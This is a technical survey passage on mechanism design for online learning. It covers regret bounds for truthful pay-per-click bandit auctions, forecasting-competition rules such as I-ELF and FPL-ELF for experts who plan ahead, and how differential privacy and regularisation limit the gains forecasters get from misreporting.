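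Suppose that no value exceeds $1. The n free rounds then cost at most n. Each ad gets n/k of them, so the error in its estimated click rate is about √(k/n). The auction may therefore choose an ad that is worse than the best by about that much in each remaining round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

n + T√(k/n).

The two terms are equal when n = k^(1/3)T^(2/3). With ten advertisers and a million rounds, that gives about 21,500 exploring rounds, an error of about 0.02, and a total regret of about 43,000. Ordinary bandit algorithms achieve √(kT), which is about 3,200 here.

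Babaioff and colleagues prove that no exploration-separated auction, meaning one whose exploration doesn't depend on the bids, can guarantee regret below order k^(1/3)T^(2/3). For example, suppose two advertisers compete over a million rounds and both value a click at $1. If their click rates are 50% and 51%, telling them apart takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 exploring rounds. An auction that explores much less will often settle on the wrong ad and lose an average of a cent in every later round. But an auction that explores that much must do so whatever the advertisers bid. If both click rates are 50% and the second advertiser bids only $0.50, each exploring round that shows her ad loses an average of 25 cents with no benefit. In general, regret is worst when the click rates differ by about T^(−1/3), and both kinds of loss are then of order T^(2/3).

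An ordinary bandit algorithm avoids this dilemma because it can stop exploring once it is clear which ad is better. If two ads differ in value by ε per round, the algorithm needs about 1/ε² rounds to tell them apart. Each time it shows the worse ad, it adds ε to its regret, so the total is about 1/ε. This is large only when the gap is small, and gaps much smaller than 1/√T add little regret over T rounds, so the worst case is about √T.

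Exploration-separated auctions have high regret even when one ad is clearly the best. If the gap between the best ad and the next best is fixed, an ordinary bandit algorithm's regret over T rounds grows with ln T. Babaioff and colleagues show that if an exploration-separated auction achieves the best worst-case rate, its regret for a fixed gap grows almost as fast as T^(2/3). When T goes from a million to a billion, ln T rises by half while T^(2/3) rises a hundredfold.

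Devanur and Kakade get the same regret rate for revenue. They call the extra factor of T^(1/6) the "price of truthfulness". This factor is 10 when T is a million rounds.

### How much the lower bound assumes

The proofs assume that the auction always shows an ad. Most also assume that nothing changes if everyone multiplies their bid by the same number, for example by bidding in cents instead of dollars. Babaioff and colleagues show that the T^(2/3) bound still holds without the second assumption. With more than two advertisers, they also need to assume that a change in one advertiser's bid never moves a round between two others. They left open whether the bound holds without this third assumption.

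Truthfulness for every click sequence is a very strict requirement, but relaxing it slightly does not remove the high regret. Devanur and Kakade prove that the T^(2/3) lower bound on regret still applies if honest bidding may fail to be the best strategy for a small constant share of click sequences. The bound also applies to an auction that chooses at random among exploration-separated rules, if honesty is best under each of them. They left open whether regret could be lower if an honest bid only had to be the best response to other honest bids.

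### Payments that are right on average

An auction can avoid the lower bound if its payments only have to be right on average. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) gives a general method for turning any monotone allocation rule into an auction that is truthful in expectation, meaning that for every click sequence, an honest bid gives the highest expected profit, averaged over the auction's own random choices.

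The method uses a small probability μ and has three steps:

1. For each advertiser separately, keep her bid with probability 1 − μ. Otherwise replace it with a random lower bid.
2. Run the allocation rule once, using the resulting bids.
3. Charge each advertiser her original bid for every click she gets. If step 1 lowered her bid, give her a rebate of 1/μ times that charge.

The rebate estimates the area in the payment formula. For the advertiser who bid $5 in the earlier example, a bid drawn at random between $0 and $5 gets 48 clicks on average, so the area is 48 × $5 = $240. The auction cannot rerun itself with a lower bid, so it uses a lower bid in the real run a small fraction μ of the time and multiplies the rebate by 1/μ to compensate.

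Lowering bids also changes how many clicks each bid wins on average, and the rebate must account for this. Each time the method lowers a bid, it therefore lowers it again with the same probability μ. An advertiser whose bid drops from $5 to $4 then gets, on average, what she would have got by bidding $4 herself.

Bandit auctions then need only a monotone allocation rule with low regret. The 2010 paper constructs a deterministic rule that is monotone for every click sequence and has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. This shows that the auctions with T^(2/3) regret were limited by missing information about payments, not by monotonicity. The paper also shows that UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that favours options with the highest optimistic estimate, is monotone on average over the clicks, so it too can be made truthful, in a weaker sense.

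### The price of random payments

The payments vary widely. With μ = 0.1, the advertiser who bids $5 pays $500 nine times in ten. About 4% of the time, the auction lowers her bid, she still gets all 100 clicks, and the auction pays her $4,500. Her expected payment is about $249, with a standard deviation of almost $1,000.

With a smaller μ, the auction loses less welfare but the rare payouts are larger. The loss is at most a fraction μ/(2 − μ) of total welfare. To keep the loss to 0.1%, or the equivalent of 1,000 rounds in a run of a million, μ must be about 0.002. An advertiser who would normally pay $500 then has a small chance of receiving $249,500.

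The auctioneer bears the risk of these payouts. An honest advertiser never pays more than her clicks are worth to her, but the auctioneer's revenue can be negative. Babaioff and colleagues suggest that an auctioneer who runs many independent auctions can average the risk out. They also report a result by Wilkens and Sivan that no general method can achieve a better trade-off between variance and welfare for all monotone allocation rules, though a particular rule might still allow one.

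The truthfulness guarantee also requires advertisers to value a rare, large payout at its full expected value. When the auction does not lower her bid, an honest advertiser pays exactly what her clicks are worth, so all of her profit comes from rebates. With μ = 0.002, she has a chance of getting a rebate about once in 500 auctions. If she ignored the rebates, or doubted that she would ever receive one, she would bid below her value, as people do in any auction where the winner pays her own bid.

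The method also does not settle the case where an adversary chooses the clicks, the usual assumption in the theory of expert advice. For that case, Babaioff and colleagues' 2008 paper gives a randomised auction with regret of order T^(2/3). Its 2013 revision listed the best possible rate as an open question, because the known algorithms with √T regret could not be combined with the method directly.

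### Why unpaid experts escape the lower bound

Zimmert and Marinov's truthful algorithms for myopic experts have regret of order √T without using money, but the experts problem differs from the auction problem.

| | Advertisers in a pay-per-click auction | Myopic experts under bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | value of a click | belief about an event |
| Reward | clicks, minus a payment | a higher chance of selection next round |
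| Effect of the report | helps decide who is chosen | affects only later choices |
| What the reward depends on | clicks at bids the advertiser did not make | the chosen expert's own loss |
| When honesty is best | for every click sequence, or on average over the auction's random choices | on average, according to the expert's belief |
| Order of regret | T^(2/3), or √T with random payments | √T |

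The fourth row explains most of the difference in regret. An advertiser always gains from more clicks, so an auction has to charge her a price that depends on what would have happened if she had bid less. An expert's reward depends only on its own loss, which the algorithm sees whenever it selects the expert.

The strict form of truthfulness that leads to T^(2/3) regret in auctions is also impossible for experts. An expert who believes an event has probability 0.7 and reports 0.7 would always have had a lower loss with a different report, either 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not. Honest forecasts can be optimal only on average, so the lower bound for auctions does not directly apply to experts, even those who plan ahead.

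Truthfulness raises regret in these auctions because the reward that would keep advertisers honest depends on events the auction never observes. The same problem can arise in other settings, and an algorithm designer can check for it by asking whether the algorithm observes everything it needs to calculate that reward. If it does not, the designer can borrow two remedies from the auctions. One is to estimate the missing quantity by scaling up rare observations, as EXP3 does with unseen losses, which adds noise. The other is to learn only from rounds that nobody's report can influence. Komiyama and colleagues take this second approach in their bandit algorithm for forward-looking experts, and attribute its T^(2/3) regret to it.

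## What changes when experts plan ahead?

WSU and its bandit variants are truthful for experts who look one round ahead, but many real experts look further. For example, a contestant wants the prize at the end of the season, and a pollster wants influence on election night.

Komiyama and colleagues, following Frongillo and colleagues, assume that in round t a forward-looking expert assigns a value of zero or more to being selected in each round from t + 1 to T + 1, with at least one value above zero. The expert then tries to maximise the expected total value of the rounds in which the algorithm selects it. A myopic expert values only the next round, a contestant who wants a final prize values only round T + 1, and an expert who discounts the future might value selection s rounds ahead at 0.9^s. The values may also change between rounds, so the model covers people who change their minds about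 how much the future matters.

An algorithm is truthful for all these experts if it is truthful for every expert who cares about only one later round. If honesty maximizes an expert's chance of selection in each later round, it also maximizes any weighted sum of those chances.

### How an expert can game WSU

Freeman and colleagues show with a small example that WSU fails this test. Two experts start with equal weights. Expert 1 believes the first event has a 0.7 chance and the second a 0.6 chance. Expert 2 reports 0.4 for the first event and 0 for the second. Expert 1 cares only about its chance of being selected in round 3.

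With two experts, WSU changes expert 1's weight in each round by

η × own weight × rival's weight × (rival's loss − own loss).

In round 2, expert 1 expects a quadratic loss of 0.24 for itself and 0.60 for its rival, so it expects to gain η × 0.36 × its own weight × its rival's weight in weight. This gain is largest when both weights are 0.5, so expert 1 wants to enter round 2 with a weight close to 0.5 whether or not the first event happens.

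With η = 0.5, an honest first report of 0.7 leaves expert 1 with a weight of 0.534 if the event happens and 0.459 if it does not. Reporting slightly less than 0.7 brings the two weights closer together. It also lowers the average weight, but for a small lie this hurts expert 1 less than the closer weights help. The best first report is about 0.694, which raises expert 1's chance of selection in round 3 by about 0.000004.

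In this example, the gain shrinks with the fifth power of η, so halving η makes it 32 times smaller. (According to the published proof, a report of 0.699 benefits the expert when η is above 0.0703. Recalculation gives a threshold of about 0.149, but the theorem still holds because a small enough lie benefits the expert at any η.) Freeman and colleagues left open whether longer runs or other beliefs could produce larger gains. They thought WSU would still be a better choice in practice than the truthful alternative they had found, even with forward-looking experts.

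### One point per event

That alternative, the Independent-Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (I-ELF), comes from forecasting competitions, where everyone plans ahead because the prize comes at the end. Witkowski and colleagues proposed it in 2018 and extended it in 2021. It has two steps.

1. Each event awards one point by lottery. With n forecasters, each forecaster's chance of the point is (1/n) × (1 − own loss + average loss of the others).
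2. After the last event, the forecaster with the most points wins, and a random draw settles ties.

Suppose three forecasters report 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, and the event happens. Their quadratic losses are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.25, so their chances of winning the point are about 42%, 26% and 32%.

This is truthful because reporting her belief on an event is a forecaster's best choice however the lotteries for the other events turn out. Winning the event's point can only help her, and a rival winning it can only hurt her. Her chance of winning it falls linearly with her own loss, as a weight does under WSU, so she maximises it by reporting her belief. The same report also minimises each rival's chance.

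I-ELF also removes the incentive to gamble that exists under Simple Max, where the forecaster with the highest total score wins. Under I-ELF, a forecaster either gets the point or does not, and her report can change only her odds of getting it.

A simpler related mechanism, ELF, picks one event at random and gives the prize to that event's lottery winner. It is truthful whatever the forecasters believe about how the events are related, but it is poor at finding the best forecaster. Each lottery gives each of the n forecasters at most a 2/n chance of winning, so with 100 forecasters even a perfect one wins at most 2% of the time, however many events there are. I-ELF's chance of picking the best forecaster approaches 100% as the number of independent events grows.

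### Why beliefs about different events must be independent

The argument for I-ELF assumes that the other lotteries give a forecaster no information about the event in question. Witkowski and colleagues call this assumption belief independence. A forecaster has a joint belief about each event's outcome and the other forecasters' reports on it, and her beliefs for different events must be independent of each other. She may still think that a rival knows more than she does about a particular event, or is better at some events than at others.

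Komiyama and colleagues explain why a forecaster might misreport without this assumption. Suppose she gives the first event a 0.5 chance, and her only rival has reported 1. She thinks that if the event happens, the rival has inside information and will easily win the rest of the contest, but that otherwise the rest will be close. The first point can therefore decide the contest only if the event does not happen, so she should report a probability close to 0.

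Elections could easily violate the assumption, because polls that miss in one state often miss in the same direction in others. The assumption also excludes a forecaster who expects her reports to influence what her rivals report later. If forecasters report on the events one at a time, the organiser must also wait for the last report before drawing any of the lotteries. Otherwise, a forecaster who had fallen too far behind to win would have no reason to report honestly.

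### How many events it takes

I-ELF needs many events because it converts precise scores into small chances of winning a point. If one of 100 forecasters is always exactly right and the other 99 are always completely wrong, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each point, and the others have just under 1% each. Simple Max would identify her after one event, but under I-ELF she can expect 20 points after 1,000 events, when the luckiest of the others typically has about 18.

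Frongillo and colleagues measure a forecaster's accuracy as 1 minus the average squared distance between her beliefs and the true probabilities. They ask how many events a rule needs to pick, with probability at least 1 − δ, a forecaster whose accuracy is within ε of the best. The table gives the proven upper bounds on this number for 100 forecasters, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Rule | Sufficient number of events | 100 forecasters |
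|---|---|---|
| I-ELF, original bound | 2(n − 1)²/ε² × ln(4(n − 1)/δ) | 17.6 million |
| I-ELF, tighter bound | 5(n − 1)/ε² × ln(4(n − 1)/δ) | 444,000 |
| Simple Max, if everyone is honest | 2/ε² × ln(n/δ) | 1,520 |

Witkowski and colleagues proved the original bound, and Frongillo and colleagues improved it. The original proof used a general inequality that allows each event to shift a forecaster's total as unpredictably as a coin flip would. But a forecaster wins a given point with probability at most 2/n, so her total varies much less. Using this smaller variance removes a factor of about n from the bound.

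The tighter bound is probably close to the truth. If the best forecaster has 99 rivals, each 0.1 less accurate than she is, a rough calculation suggests that I-ELF needs about 200,000 events to pick her 95% of the time. The target isn't demanding either, since a forecaster whose beliefs are off by 0.3 on every event has an accuracy of 0.91, which is within 0.1 of perfect.

Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and scored only 63 games. For that many forecasters, the tighter bound is about 2.3 million events. Frongillo and colleagues also prove that the number of events I-ELF needs must grow at least as fast as n ln n, as it must for any truthful rule that, like I-ELF, awards one point per event and treats all forecasters alike. With honest forecasters, the number needed grows only with ln n. They list as an open question whether an exactly truthful rule of a different kind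 could do better.

### From a contest to a learning algorithm

An operator can turn any such contest into an online algorithm by running it in each round on all past rounds and following the winner's advice. Freeman and colleagues did this with I-ELF in 2020, but they had to change the lottery first.

The problem appears with two experts when one always reports 0 and the other always reports 1. The expert who is right always wins the point, so the lottery is no longer random and the algorithm follows whichever expert has been right more often. If the outcome always goes against the current leader, the algorithm alternates between two kinds of rounds. When the experts are tied, it picks one at random and loses 0.5 on average. One expert then leads by a point, the algorithm follows it and loses 1, and the experts are tied again. Over 1,000 rounds the algorithm loses about 750 and each expert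 loses 500, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Their version, ELF-X, replaces the average loss of the other experts with the average loss of all the experts. In the example, this lowers the correct expert's chance of the point from 100% to 75%. ELF-X is truthful for forward-looking experts, and in tests on FiveThirtyEight's football forecasts its regret per round seemed to shrink over time. But its regret was higher than WSU's, especially with many experts, and Freeman and colleagues could not prove that it was a no-regret algorithm.

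### FPL-ELF

Komiyama and colleagues published the first proof of this kind in February 2025, for a modified algorithm called FPL-ELF. It awards "sad points", which count against an expert. In each round, the algorithm does the following for every past round:

1. It draws one of the K experts at random as the candidate.
2. It gives the candidate a sad point with probability 1/2 + (candidate's loss in that round)/4. Nobody else can get a point for that round.

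It then follows the expert with the fewest sad points, using tiny random numbers to break ties. In the next round, it discards all the draws and starts again.

With ten experts, an expert who made a perfect forecast has a 5% chance of getting a sad point for that round, and one who was completely wrong has a 7.5% chance. An expert's report affects only its own chance, which rises linearly with its loss, so the honest report is again best. This holds for all later rounds at once if the expert's beliefs are independent across rounds.

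Redrawing the points preserves this incentive. If the points were permanent, an expert who learned that it was 50 sad points behind with 40 rounds left would know it could not catch up, and would no longer care what it reported. With fresh draws, every expert always has some chance of coming first, so each report could still affect whether it does.

The incentive to report honestly is strict but weak. Suppose ten equally good experts have been through 10,000 rounds, and one reports 1 when it believes the probability is 0.7. This raises its chance of a sad point in that round by 0.09/40, or about 0.002. An extra sad point would lower its chance of selection by roughly 0.7 percentage points, so the lie lowers its chance of being selected in the next round by about 0.000015. An expert who cares about thousands of later rounds loses more in total, but still less than one selection.

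### Why FPL-ELF has no regret

The regret proof uses sad points as noisy measurements of loss. Multiplying an expert's sad points for a round by 4K, where K is the number of experts, and subtracting 2 gives a number whose average equals the expert's loss. For example, with ten experts, an expert with a loss of 0.4 has a 6% chance of a sad point. The rescaled number is 38 if the expert gets the point and −2 otherwise, so its average is 0.06 × 38 − 0.94 × 2 = 0.4.

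Choosing the expert with the fewest sad points is therefore the same as adding random noise to each expert's total loss and choosing the expert with the lowest result. This standard method, called Follow the Perturbed Leader, dates back to work by James Hannan in 1957. The unmodified I-ELF failed because an adversary could predict the leader, and the noise prevents this. FPL-ELF's noise is unusual because it depends on the losses and because when one expert gets a sad point, no other expert can get one in that round.

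There are two sources of regret:

- The noise can make a worse expert look like the best one. This adds regret of order √(KT ln K).
- The algorithm chooses before it sees the current round's loss. If it could see one round ahead, the noise would be its only source of regret, so the delay matters only in rounds after which the leader changes.

A change of leader adds at most 4K on the rescaled measure. It happens only if the leader is the candidate, which has probability 1/K, and another expert is within one point of the leader. After t rounds, the probability that another expert is that close is of order √(K/t), ignoring logarithms. The expected amount added per round is therefore about 4K × (1/K) × √(K/t) = 4√(K/t), which sums to about 8√(KT) over T rounds.

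This calculation explains why the points are sad points. If points counted in an expert's favour, the leader could lose its place whenever another expert won one, which would happen in most rounds. With sad points, the leader can lose its place only when it is the candidate.

The proven regret is of order √(KT) × ln T when there are at least as many rounds as experts. Komiyama and colleagues believe that the factor of ln T comes from their proof and not from the algorithm. The proof also assumes that the outcomes and the experts' beliefs do not depend on what the algorithm does. This lets them analyse an easier version of the algorithm that never redraws its points, because both versions select each expert with the same probability in every round and so have the same expected regret.

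Without the ln T, the formula gives a regret of about 3,200 for ten experts and a million rounds, compared with 1,500 for WSU. With 100 experts, the figures are 10,000 and 2,100. Planning ahead therefore changes little about how regret grows with the number of rounds, but with this algorithm it makes regret much higher when there are many experts.

### Does a large panel have to cost more?

The extra regret arises because only one expert's loss can count in each lottery, although the algorithm sees all of them. Letting every expert independently draw a sad point for every round would make the regret grow with K about as slowly as Hedge's does, but Komiyama and colleagues prove that this version is not truthful, even with two experts and two rounds.

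Suppose an expert believes that each round's event has probability 0.5. Its rival reports 1 in the first round, and the expert thinks the rival will be exactly right in the second. Since the expert expects to do worse than its rival in the second round, its own sad point in the first matters slightly more if the rival gets one too. The rival is more likely to get one if the first event does not happen. The expert therefore cares a little more about its loss when the event does not happen, and its best first report is about 0.495. MWU has the same kind of distortion. With a single candidate per round, two experts never get sad points in the same round, so the distortion disappears.

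Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm that is strictly truthful for forward-looking experts can have regret below order √(KT), but they could not prove it. The only proven lower bound is √(T ln K), which applies even when every expert is honest, so there may still be a truthful algorithm whose regret grows much more slowly with the number of experts.

### When the algorithm hears only one expert

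The bandit version of FPL-ELF sets aside a random fraction ε of rounds for exploring. In those rounds, it picks an expert uniformly at random and records the loss. In all other rounds, it follows the expert with the fewest sad points from the exploring rounds. This is the exploration-separated design used in the pay-per-click auctions, except that the exploring rounds are chosen at random.

As in those auctions, exploring more adds regret but reduces the errors that come from having little data. The best balance is ε = (K/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3)K^(1/3) × ln T. For ten experts and a million rounds, the algorithm explores in about 21,500 rounds. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, its regret is also about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for the best truthful algorithm for myopic experts.

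As of early 2025, Komiyama and colleagues knew of no earlier no-regret algorithm for forward-looking experts under bandit feedback, even an approximately truthful one. They conjecture that no truthful algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) regret. There is reason to be cautious about this conjecture, because the same rate for myopic experts turned out to come from a flaw in WSU-UX that a small change removed.

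An operator using this algorithm should not tell the chosen expert whether the round is for exploring. Reports in the other rounds do not affect later selections, so an expert who knew it was in one would have no reason to be honest. Even without being told, a favourite that the algorithm picks in almost every round of the example above can work out that its report affects later selections only about once in 450 times. It could easily care more about pleasing an audience or a client than about that small chance.

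The operator can avoid most of the extra regret by paying for a second report in each round. The algorithm follows one expert as usual and also hears from another, picked at random, whose loss it uses only for learning. Komiyama and colleagues note that this doubles the payment per round but brings the regret back to order √(KT) × ln T, the same as when every expert reports. With 100 experts, the operator needs 2 reports per round instead of 100.

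### Buyers who can wait

In repeated sales, planning ahead can make learning impossible. Suppose a buyer values an advertising slot at $1 in every round. The seller asks for $0.80 and will permanently cut the price by $0.10 if she refuses. Refusing costs her $0.20 now and saves her $0.10 in every later round. If she values each round at 0.9 times the one before, the savings are worth $0.90 and she should refuse. At 0.5 times, they are worth $0.10 and she should buy. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed showed in 2013 that a seller can learn prices with vanishing regret relative to the revenue from an honest buyer if buyers discount the future. If buyers do not discount, every pricing algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. FPL-ELF does not require experts to discount the future, because a forecaster who reveals its belief improves its own chance of selection, while a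 buyer who reveals a high value only raises the price she pays.

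## Can stable or private algorithms make lying nearly pointless?

The exactly truthful algorithms for experts who plan ahead have high regret when there are many experts. An operator can accept a weaker guarantee by making sure that no single report changes the algorithm's choice by much, so that an expert may still gain by lying, but only a little. Computer scientists originally developed a precise version of this idea to protect people whose records go into a database.

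### Differential privacy

A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε). With ε = 0.1, the change can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. This must hold for every data set and every possible change to any one person's data, so anyone who sees the output learns little about one person's record.

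McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that the same property limits the gain from lying. Suppose a participant values every outcome between 0 and 1. Write H for the value she expects if she is honest and L for the value she expects if she lies. Her lie changes one person's data, so it raises the probability of each outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε), and L is therefore at most exp(ε) × H. Rearranged, this gives

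H ≥ exp(−ε) × L ≥ (1 − ε) × L ≥ L − ε.

A participant gains at most ε by lying, which is approximate truthfulness in gains. The derivation does not depend on what the participant wants, so it also covers participants who care about the decision itself rather than being selected.

### One lie under Hedge

Hedge already has this property. McSherry and Talwar's main tool, the exponential mechanism, picks an option with probability proportional to

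exp(ε × quality / (2 × sensitivity)),

where sensitivity is the most that one person can change the quality of any option. Hedge uses the same formula, with experts as the options and minus the total loss as the quality. The general theorem would make Hedge 2η-private for a single report. The factor of 2 is unnecessary here, because an expert's report affects only its own total loss.

If Hedge runs for 10,000 rounds with ten experts and a learning rate of η = √(8 ln K / T), or about 0.043, one report can change an expert's loss by at most 1, so it can multiply the expert's weight by at most exp(0.043) = 1.044. The expert's selection probability can grow by no more than the same factor, for example from 10% to 10.4%. If nobody else changes their reports, this limit applies in every later round. An expert whom Hedge would have followed in 1,000 later rounds on average can therefore gain at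 most 44 more with one lie.

The actual gains from lying are much smaller than the privacy bound allows, because the bound doesn't depend on the loss being proper. Suppose the ten experts have equal weights, one believes the probability is 0.5, and the rest report 0. Under the quadratic loss, that expert's best report is about 0.509, which raises its next selection probability by about 0.0000003 compared with reporting 0.5. The privacy bound would allow a gain of 0.0044.

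### Many lies

The bound weakens as an expert changes more reports, because the factor for k changed reports is exp(kη). For an expert with a 10% chance of selection, the bound exceeds 100% after only 54 changed reports and no longer restricts anything. If the expert lies in all 10,000 rounds, the factor is exp(429), which has 187 digits.

In general, collusion has the same effect, since k people who each change one report can raise a probability by a factor of up to exp(kε). The resilience to coalitions that McSherry and Talwar attribute to private mechanisms is therefore guaranteed only for coalitions that are small compared with 1/ε. Hedge gives better protection within a single round, because each weight changes by a factor of at most exp(η) however many experts lie together. No selection probability can then rise by a factor of more than exp(2η), which is about 1.09 in the example.

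*Differentially Private Online Learning* (2011) credits earlier work with separating event-level privacy, which protects a single entry, from user-level privacy, which protects everything one person contributes. Hedge has event-level privacy. No useful algorithm for expert advice can have user-level privacy with a small ε, because it has to respond to an expert's whole record to learn who is good. Suppose ten experts are always completely wrong. On average, the algorithm follows at least one of them in at most 10% of rounds. If that expert were perfect instead, an algorithm with user-level privacy and ε = 1 could follow it in at most 27% of rounds, so it would lose at least 0.73 per round while the best expert lost nothing.

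### Small gains and small losses

If one report hardly affects the outcome, honesty is nearly optimal, but so is every other report. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, raises this objection and asks why anyone would then tell the truth. In the Hedge example, an expert who believes 0.5 and reports 1 lowers its next selection probability by only about 0.001. A forecaster who wants to please a client could easily accept that loss.

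A contest can also satisfy the definition without improving anything. Suppose it picks its winner at random 99% of the time and otherwise gives the prize to the highest score. Lying can raise anyone's chance of winning by at most one percentage point, but the best lies are exactly as extreme as they would be if the highest score always won.

Roth addresses this by using privacy for only part of the mechanism. In his example, a seller with unlimited copies of a product asks each bidder what a copy is worth to her, between $0 and $1. The exponential mechanism picks a single price that brings in high revenue, and every bidder who bid at least that price buys a copy and pays it. A bid has little effect on the price, but it decides whether the bidder gets a copy. If she bids far below her value, she may miss a copy she wanted, and if she bids far above it, she may pay more than the copy is worth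 to her. Honesty is still approximately best, but many lies now leave her worse off.

The mechanism loses a smaller share of revenue when there are more bidders. Suppose a million bidders have values spread evenly between $0 and $1. The best price is $0.50, which earns $250,000. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 possible prices, the mechanism earns at most about $3,300 (1.3%) less than that with 99% probability. With 10,000 bidders, the best price earns only $2,500 and the limit on the shortfall is about $2,300, so the guarantee is almost worthless. Roth suggests shrinking ε as 1/√(number of bidders), so that both the gain from lying and the share of revenue lost go to zero as the market grows.

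*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) goes further and makes honesty exactly optimal in some settings. It usually runs a private mechanism, but with a small probability it runs a second one designed only to punish lies. If lying gains a participant at most ε in the private mechanism and loses them at least c in the other, running the second one slightly more than a fraction ε/c of the time is enough. The result falls short of the optimum by order 1/√(number of participants). *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) instead makes the exponential mechanism exactly truthful by adding payments, but this doesn't apply to experts who are rewarded only with weight and neither pay nor get paid.

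### Reports that stay close to beliefs

Frongillo and colleagues use a stronger definition for forecasters. They call a mechanism γ-approximately truthful if every report further than γ from the forecaster's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report gives her a better chance of selection whatever the others report. This is approximate truthfulness in reports, and it assumes only that forecasters avoid reports that are certain to be worse than another one. The contest with a 99% random draw does not meet this definition.

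They get this property from regularisation. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *How (Not) to Run a Forecasting Competition*, blame the failure of Simple Max on its sensitivity, since a small change in one report can change the winner. Follow the Regularised Leader (FTRL), a family of learning algorithms, reduces the sensitivity by choosing the selection probabilities that maximise

η × (expected total score) − penalty.

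Without the penalty, this rule puts all the probability on the top scorer, as Simple Max does. If the penalty is the sum of p × ln p over all the selection probabilities p, the result is Hedge. This penalty is lowest when the probabilities are equal, so it takes many events to move them far apart.

A forecaster's best report depends on how much extra score is worth to her in each outcome. As with MWU, her best odds are her believed odds multiplied by the ratio of those two worths. One event changes each forecaster's total score by at most 1, so when η is small the ratio is close to 1 and her best report is close to her belief. Frongillo and colleagues prove that Hedge is 4η-approximately truthful when η is below 1/4. A direct calculation for Hedge gives a tighter bound, because the ratio is at most exp(2η) and multiplying the odds by that moves a probability by at most about η/2. With η =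 0.043, her best report can be about 0.17 from her belief under their bound, but only about 0.02 under the tighter one.

This argument holds the outcomes of all other events fixed, but the forecaster doesn't know them when she reports. Whatever those outcomes are, her chance of winning falls as her report moves further than γ from her belief. Her chance averaged over the possible outcomes therefore falls too, so any report more than γ away is worse than one exactly γ away. Like I-ELF, this step requires her to believe that the events are independent. The same reasoning applies to her selection in each later round, so the limit also holds for forward-looking experts. Unlike the privacy bound, it doesn't get weaker when an expert reports in every round.

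The sum of squared probabilities, another common penalty, does not work because it gives forecasters who are far enough behind no chance of selection. Small changes in their reports then make no difference, so they have no reason to be honest.

### How many events, and how much regret

To use Hedge in a contest, the organiser applies it once, to the total scores after the last event. Frongillo and colleagues show that it picks a forecaster whose accuracy is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, after 200 ln(2n/δ)/ε² events, where n is the number of forecasters and η = ε/40. (Here ε measures accuracy, not privacy.) They divide the gap ε between the best forecaster and a bad one into five parts:

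- two for luck in the two forecasters' scores
- two for their misreporting
- one for the randomness of Hedge's choice

If none of these errors exceeds its share, Hedge does not pick the bad forecaster. The tighter limit on misreporting allows η = ε/5 in the same proof, which reduces the number of events to 25 ln(2n/δ)/ε². The table again uses 100 forecasters, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Rule | What it assumes about forecasters | Sufficient number of events |
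|---|---|---|
| I-ELF, tighter bound | they are honest, which is optimal | 444,000 |
| Hedge, published bound | they avoid dominated reports | 166,000 |
| Hedge, tighter limit on misreporting | they avoid dominated reports | 21,000 |
| Simple Max | they are honest, although lying can pay | 1,520 |

The number of events Hedge needs grows with ln n, as it does for Simple Max with honest forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues prove that no rule can do better than order (ln n)/ε², even if it knows every forecaster's beliefs. The 1/ε² term appears even with two forecasters, one who always reports 1 and one who always reports 0. If events happen with probability either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, finding out which takes about 1/ε² events, just as it takes many tosses to spot a slightly biased coin. The constants still matter in practice, because even the lower figure for Hedge would be about 24,000 events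 for Kaggle's 2017 contest, which scored 63 games.

The online result has a similar structure. If every report is within 4η of the belief, misreporting changes an expert's quadratic loss by at most 8η per round. Adding this to a standard regret bound for Hedge gives a belief regret of at most

10ηT + (ln K)/η,

which is 2√(10T ln K) with the best η. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 960, compared with 107 for Hedge with honest experts. The tighter limit on misreporting, together with Hedge's sharper regret bound, reduces the 960 to about 320. This was the first no-regret guarantee for forward-looking experts. It grows with √(ln K), while FPL-ELF's exact truthfulness comes with a regret that grows with √K.

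The guarantee assumes that the other experts' reports are fixed. It does not cover an expert who expects their report to change what rivals report later, although Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to that case. They also worry that experts who can gain by strategising may spend time modelling their rivals instead of forecasting. A smaller η reduces the temptation, but halving η doubles the number of events the contest needs. They leave open how small η must be to stop people from strategising in practice.

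### Why stability also helps learning

Protection against lying would be less attractive if it made learning much worse. Although their aim is not privacy, Abernethy, Jung and colleagues (2017) show in *Online Learning via the Differential Privacy Lens* that stability and low regret are closely related. They call an algorithm one-step differentially stable if seeing one more round of losses changes its selection probabilities by a factor of at most exp(ε).

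Their proof compares the algorithm with an imaginary version that sees each round's losses before choosing. Because the real algorithm is stable, its probabilities are within a factor of exp(ε) of the imaginary one's, and so is its total loss. If L is the best expert's total loss and ε is at most 1, then

regret ≤ 2εL + 3 × (regret of the imaginary version).

For Hedge, ε equals η, and the imaginary version has regret of at most (ln K)/η. A small η therefore limits both the gain from a single lie and the regret added by choosing before seeing the losses, but it also slows learning, which increases the (ln K)/η term.

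The bound is most useful when one expert is very good. With ten experts and L = 100, the best η is about 0.19 and the regret is at most about 74, however long the run. The protection against lying is then weaker, because one report can raise a selection probability by a factor of 1.2 rather than 1.044. The operator has to choose between learning faster from a very good expert and limiting the influence of each report.

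Stability is harder to achieve under bandit feedback because the estimated losses can be very large. Abernethy and colleagues introduce stricter measures of stability to deal with them. Large estimates also weaken the protection against lies. With ten experts and a million rounds, EXP3's usual learning rate is about 0.0007. If it picks an expert whose selection probability is 0.001, that expert's report in that round can change its weight by a factor of almost 2.

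### Learning prices from patient buyers

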